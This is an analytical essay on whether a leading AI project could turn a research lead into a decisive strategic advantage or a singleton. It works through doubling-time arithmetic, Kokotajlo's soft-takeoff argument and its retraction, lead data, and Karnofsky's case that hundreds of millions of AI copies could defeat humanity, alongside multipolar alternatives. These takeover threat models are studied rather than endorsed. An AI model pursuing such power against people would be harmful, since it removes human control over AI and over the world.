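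In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) answer sceptics such as Thorstad partly with evidence about whether research effort grows fast enough to offset rising difficulty. The key number is *r*, roughly how many times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Growth speeds up if *r* is above 1. For linear programming, a common type of optimisation problem, one estimate puts *r* between 0.82 and 2.42, so it is uncertain whether growth would speed up or slow down. They also defend a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they consider nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to support.

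A reader of their work questioned whether twice as much computing power would give twice as many researchers, since every copy of an AI has the same training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini replied that copying a talented researcher, Ava, might be better than hiring more engineers, because each new hire tends to be less able than the last, and copies of Ava can retrain and work on different problems. The reader thought a few copies would help but a whole company of them would be "a literal groupthink factory". The experiments in which thirty copies gave hardly more variety than one support the reader's view, at least when all the copies are answering the same question. Kirk-Giannini's reply is stronger for work the copies can divide among themselves.

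### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose that capability doubles every *T* months, and that the follower reaches each level *L* months after the leader. The leader then has

2^(*L*/*T*)

times the follower's capability. With a lead of four months and a doubling time of four months, that is twice as much. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead covers almost nine doublings, and the leader has about 400 times the follower's capability.

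| Follower's delay | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 2 times | 16 times | about 400 times |
| Seven weeks | 1.3 times | 3 times | 11 times |
| Two weeks | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |

This can happen even if the two AIs are the same in kind. The follower's AI takes exactly the same path as the leader's, only later.

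However, the calculation only works for a quantity that can meaningfully double, such as effective computing power. If that grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it doubles about every 3.6 months, so a developer with a four-month lead has about 2.2 times as much as its rival. The calculation doesn't work for the Epoch Capabilities Index, because a model with twice the score wouldn't be twice as capable. If intelligence is a bundle of abilities, each may have its own doubling time. The leader could then be 400 times ahead at writing code, on some measure, and barely ahead at running experiments.

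Bottlenecks, which Thorstad also stresses, limit the margin, just as work that can't be divided limits what extra copies can achieve. Suppose capability doubles every four months today, and a fifth of the work, such as building chip factories and waiting for experiments, can't go any faster. However clever the AI researchers become, the doubling time can't fall below 0.8 months, so a project with a four-month lead can be at most 2⁵, or 32, times as capable as its rival. If half the work can't be sped up, it can be at most four times as capable.

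Growth also has to continue until the leader has used its advantage. If the leader gets stuck at some level, a follower four months behind will reach the same level four months later.

### Two cars and a strong wind

The calculation also assumes that the follower's delay stays at four months while everything speeds up. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a leader could keep or extend its lead even without a sudden explosion. He used "soft takeoff" to mean progress like that of the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

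He started from military history, claiming that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860 because of iron-hulled steamships. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, he reasoned, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to take over the world this way.

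He thought a project could build up such a lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because it could keep its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's public ones. Leaks wouldn't necessarily speed up along with research, because the people who leak and spy would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

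The historical part of this argument is suggestive, but it compares armies and fleets, and defeating an army is easier than ruling a country afterwards. Kokotajlo himself found a more serious problem in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he withdrew a key step because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

He explains the difference with two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. He then supposes that 90% of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that blows on both cars equally, representing discoveries that everyone can use. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

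Whether the four-month lead lasts depends on the same distinction. If each company's progress depends only on its own AI, the leader speeds up first and the follower repeats its path four months later, so the lead stays at four months while the leader's margin grows from 2 times to 400 times. If all the progress comes from discoveries that both companies can use, they speed up on the same day, so the margin stays at 2 times and the lead shrinks to two weeks.

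Real companies would be somewhere in between. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* concludes that if the leader produces only a small share of the general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century. Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation for that figure, but a leader's margin does depend on how much of its progress is private as well as on how good its AI is.

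### Who has led so far

Since GPT-4's year at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, models have typically held the lead for about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of lead since February 2024, but the index ranks models, not companies, so some of these changes may be a company replacing its own best model.

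Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are close behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have been four months behind the best closed models on average, or 8 points on the index. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

The real gap may be larger, since developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though its data were imperfect. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models as a group have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

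These figures count against the idea that a lead in AI widens automatically. But they come from a period when humans did most of the research and companies sold their best models soon after finishing them. Rivals could study the leader's products, hire its staff, and buy similar AI tools to speed up their programmers, so those tools helped the leader and its rivals alike.

Automated research could change this. A company whose AI was an excellent researcher might keep it for internal use, and then only that company would speed up. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to "go quiet" at about this point. The index would no longer show the true leader, because outsiders can't test a model they can't use. If stealing a secret or hiring an expert still took four months, the follower would fall several doublings behind in that time.

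Automation could also help the follower, whose own AIs might reverse-engineer a rival's product much faster than people can. The study of AlphaZero's chess concepts suggested that learning an idea from examples takes far less training than discovering it. The short reigns on the index are therefore good evidence about today's competition but weak evidence about what would happen once AIs do most of the research.

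### Turning a lead into power

The effect of even a 400-fold margin could vary greatly between contests. In the board game Hex, a player with 400 times its opponent's computing power would win 99.8% of the time, according to the rule that fitted the experiments.

Predicting an opponent may be much less rewarding. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) points out that the work needed to solve many problems grows exponentially with their size. If looking one step further ahead doubles the work, 400 times as much computing power allows fewer than nine extra steps. Takahashi therefore thinks that a slight edge in prediction wouldn't be enough for dominance, and that a leader would need orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else to be safe from surprises.

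A qualitative gap would matter a great deal because a leader with a better method, like the algebra in the lamp puzzle, could look much further ahead on the same hardware. Otherwise, it would need to control most of the world's computers.

Power also depends on physical things. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, observes that a mind can affect the world only through the systems it is connected to, such as factories, weapons and communication channels. If a plan needs a radio transmitter every thousand feet around the world, even a brilliant planner can't begin it until someone has built the transmitters, which gives everyone else time to respond.

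*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, makes a similar point with nuclear weapons. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first bomb exploded in July 1945, and the American monopoly that followed didn't give the United States control of the world. A leading AI's rivals would only need to hold out, which is usually quicker and easier than gaining the strength to dominate. A four-month lead looks short compared with the seven years from fission to the bomb, although a cyber attack might need much less time and construction than a bomb did.

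The economic route could be slower and require no attack. If AI can do most or all work, the number of AI systems a country can run would largely determine its economic power, much as labour does today. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi considers this form of competition straightforward, even if no country achieves full dominance.

A leader with enough power would still have to use it to hold its rivals back. As Wu summarises Bostrom's argument, people with a decisive advantage may hesitate to use it because they are uncertain, have limited ambitions or can't coordinate, and these constraints may be weaker in an AI. An AI's parts can also share its goals completely, so none of them has a motive to leak its secrets. Wu objects that rivals may not need the leader's secrets, because they can develop their own systems, and that a leader can't shut down a project it doesn't know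 about. Stopping every rival therefore depends heavily on surveillance and control of scarce supplies such as chips. A leader with a qualitatively better mind could still lack either one.

### Winning without a better mind

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs could defeat humanity even if none of them was more intelligent than a person. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. These copies would outnumber the people of most countries, and they could do research, earn money and build up resources.

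This route needs neither a qualitative gap nor a single scale, provided the copies can do the relevant kinds of work. But Karnofsky's argument is about AIs against people. A rival company with as many computers could run as many copies of its own system. To form a singleton, one group of copies would need a head start or far more hardware than the others, and its members would have to keep acting together. If the copies developed different goals, they might become competing powers.

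Bostrom's definition also allows a singleton to arise by agreement. The countries involved would need reliable ways to detect anyone secretly building a powerful AI, and enough combined strength to stop them. None of them would have to own the most intelligent system. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed an "AI Nanny", an only mildly superhuman system with strong surveillance powers that would delay other AIs until people had solved the safety problems.

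"AI 2040", a plan that Kokotajlo wrote with many co-authors and discussed on a Lawfare podcast, is a more limited example. It proposes that the United States and China make their AI research extremely transparent to each other, so that neither feels forced to race and both can delay superintelligence. Two governments that watch each other don't form a singleton, but a permanent body with the power to enforce such an agreement on everyone could come close to one, at least within AI.

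A narrow system might be enough if it were superhuman in the right domain. Sotos calls such programs "savants" and argues that people who use them will become dangerous before any superintelligence exists, since a superintelligence would need the same skills and many more. If 3,000 people can end civilisation and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, his formula gives civilisation a median remaining lifetime of 231 years. Adding a superintelligence that is no more likely to end civilisation than one of those people would shorten this by only 28 days.

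The result depends on that comparison, though. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year. In a world with 3,000 such people, it would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. Another 50,000 people with the same dangerous ability would add about as much risk, and he still considers the superintelligence less important because he thinks those people are more likely and will come sooner.

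His argument also concerns destruction, but a singleton has to rule. A narrow system that could only destroy might leave its owner with nothing to govern, or with rivals who could destroy just as much in return. A system that could quietly disable other countries' weapons and computers would bring its owner much closer to a decisive advantage. That owner would need to be unrivalled at breaking into computers but could be ordinary at everything else.

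### The case for many powers

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubts that advanced AI will take the form of a single agent. In a 2019 report, he described an arrangement he calls comprehensive AI services, in which separate systems translate, design chips, write programs and do research, and some develop new services. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, including improving AI itself, without any one system having its own long-term plan for the world.

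If Drexler is right, an intelligence explosion could happen across a whole industry without producing a dominant mind. This weakens the link between rapid progress and a single AI in control, but it doesn't rule out a single owner. A company that kept the best research services for itself would speed up before its competitors, just as a company with one brilliant AI researcher would. Customers may also prefer one agent that can handle a whole project to dozens of services that they have to coordinate.

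*A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* (Paquette, 2020) argues that a lone system couldn't get far ahead of everyone else because knowledge is inherently social. Words have only the meanings that people give them, so someone has to teach a machine before it can learn from books. Paquette thought it would take at least a year to bring a system up to high-school level and at least another year for it to read every book. To know more than all of humanity, it would then have to learn from everyone and make further discoveries without sharing them.

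The claim about teaching looks weaker now that language models have learned a great deal from huge collections of text without anyone explaining the words to them. The claim that progress depends on other people's discoveries, which is essentially Kokotajlo's wind, has held up better. But a million copies of an AI that argue with one another and check one another's experiments would be a society of their own. Whether they could do without everyone else would depend on how varied their ideas were and whether they had their own laboratories.

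Wu gives another reason to expect many powers. If building a powerful AI turns out to take only a few simple principles, small teams or even individuals could do it in secret, and no leader could find every project. This is plausible if the necessary hardware is cheap, but less so as long as the best systems need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

Takahashi distinguishes two kinds of world with many powers. In the "ecosystem" scenario, AIs stop improving before any can gain a decisive advantage, and come to depend on one another so much that nobody can switch them off. In the "multipolar" scenario, a singleton remains technically possible, but treaties or other forces prevent it. A temporary lead gained by chance could still become permanent if its holder turned it into a decisive advantage before the others caught up.

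That possibility makes a multipolar world hard to sustain. A singleton has to arise only once, because by definition it can then prevent threats to its supremacy, while a balance of power has to survive every new invention. If there were a 1% chance each year that someone gained a lead and made it permanent, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 63%.
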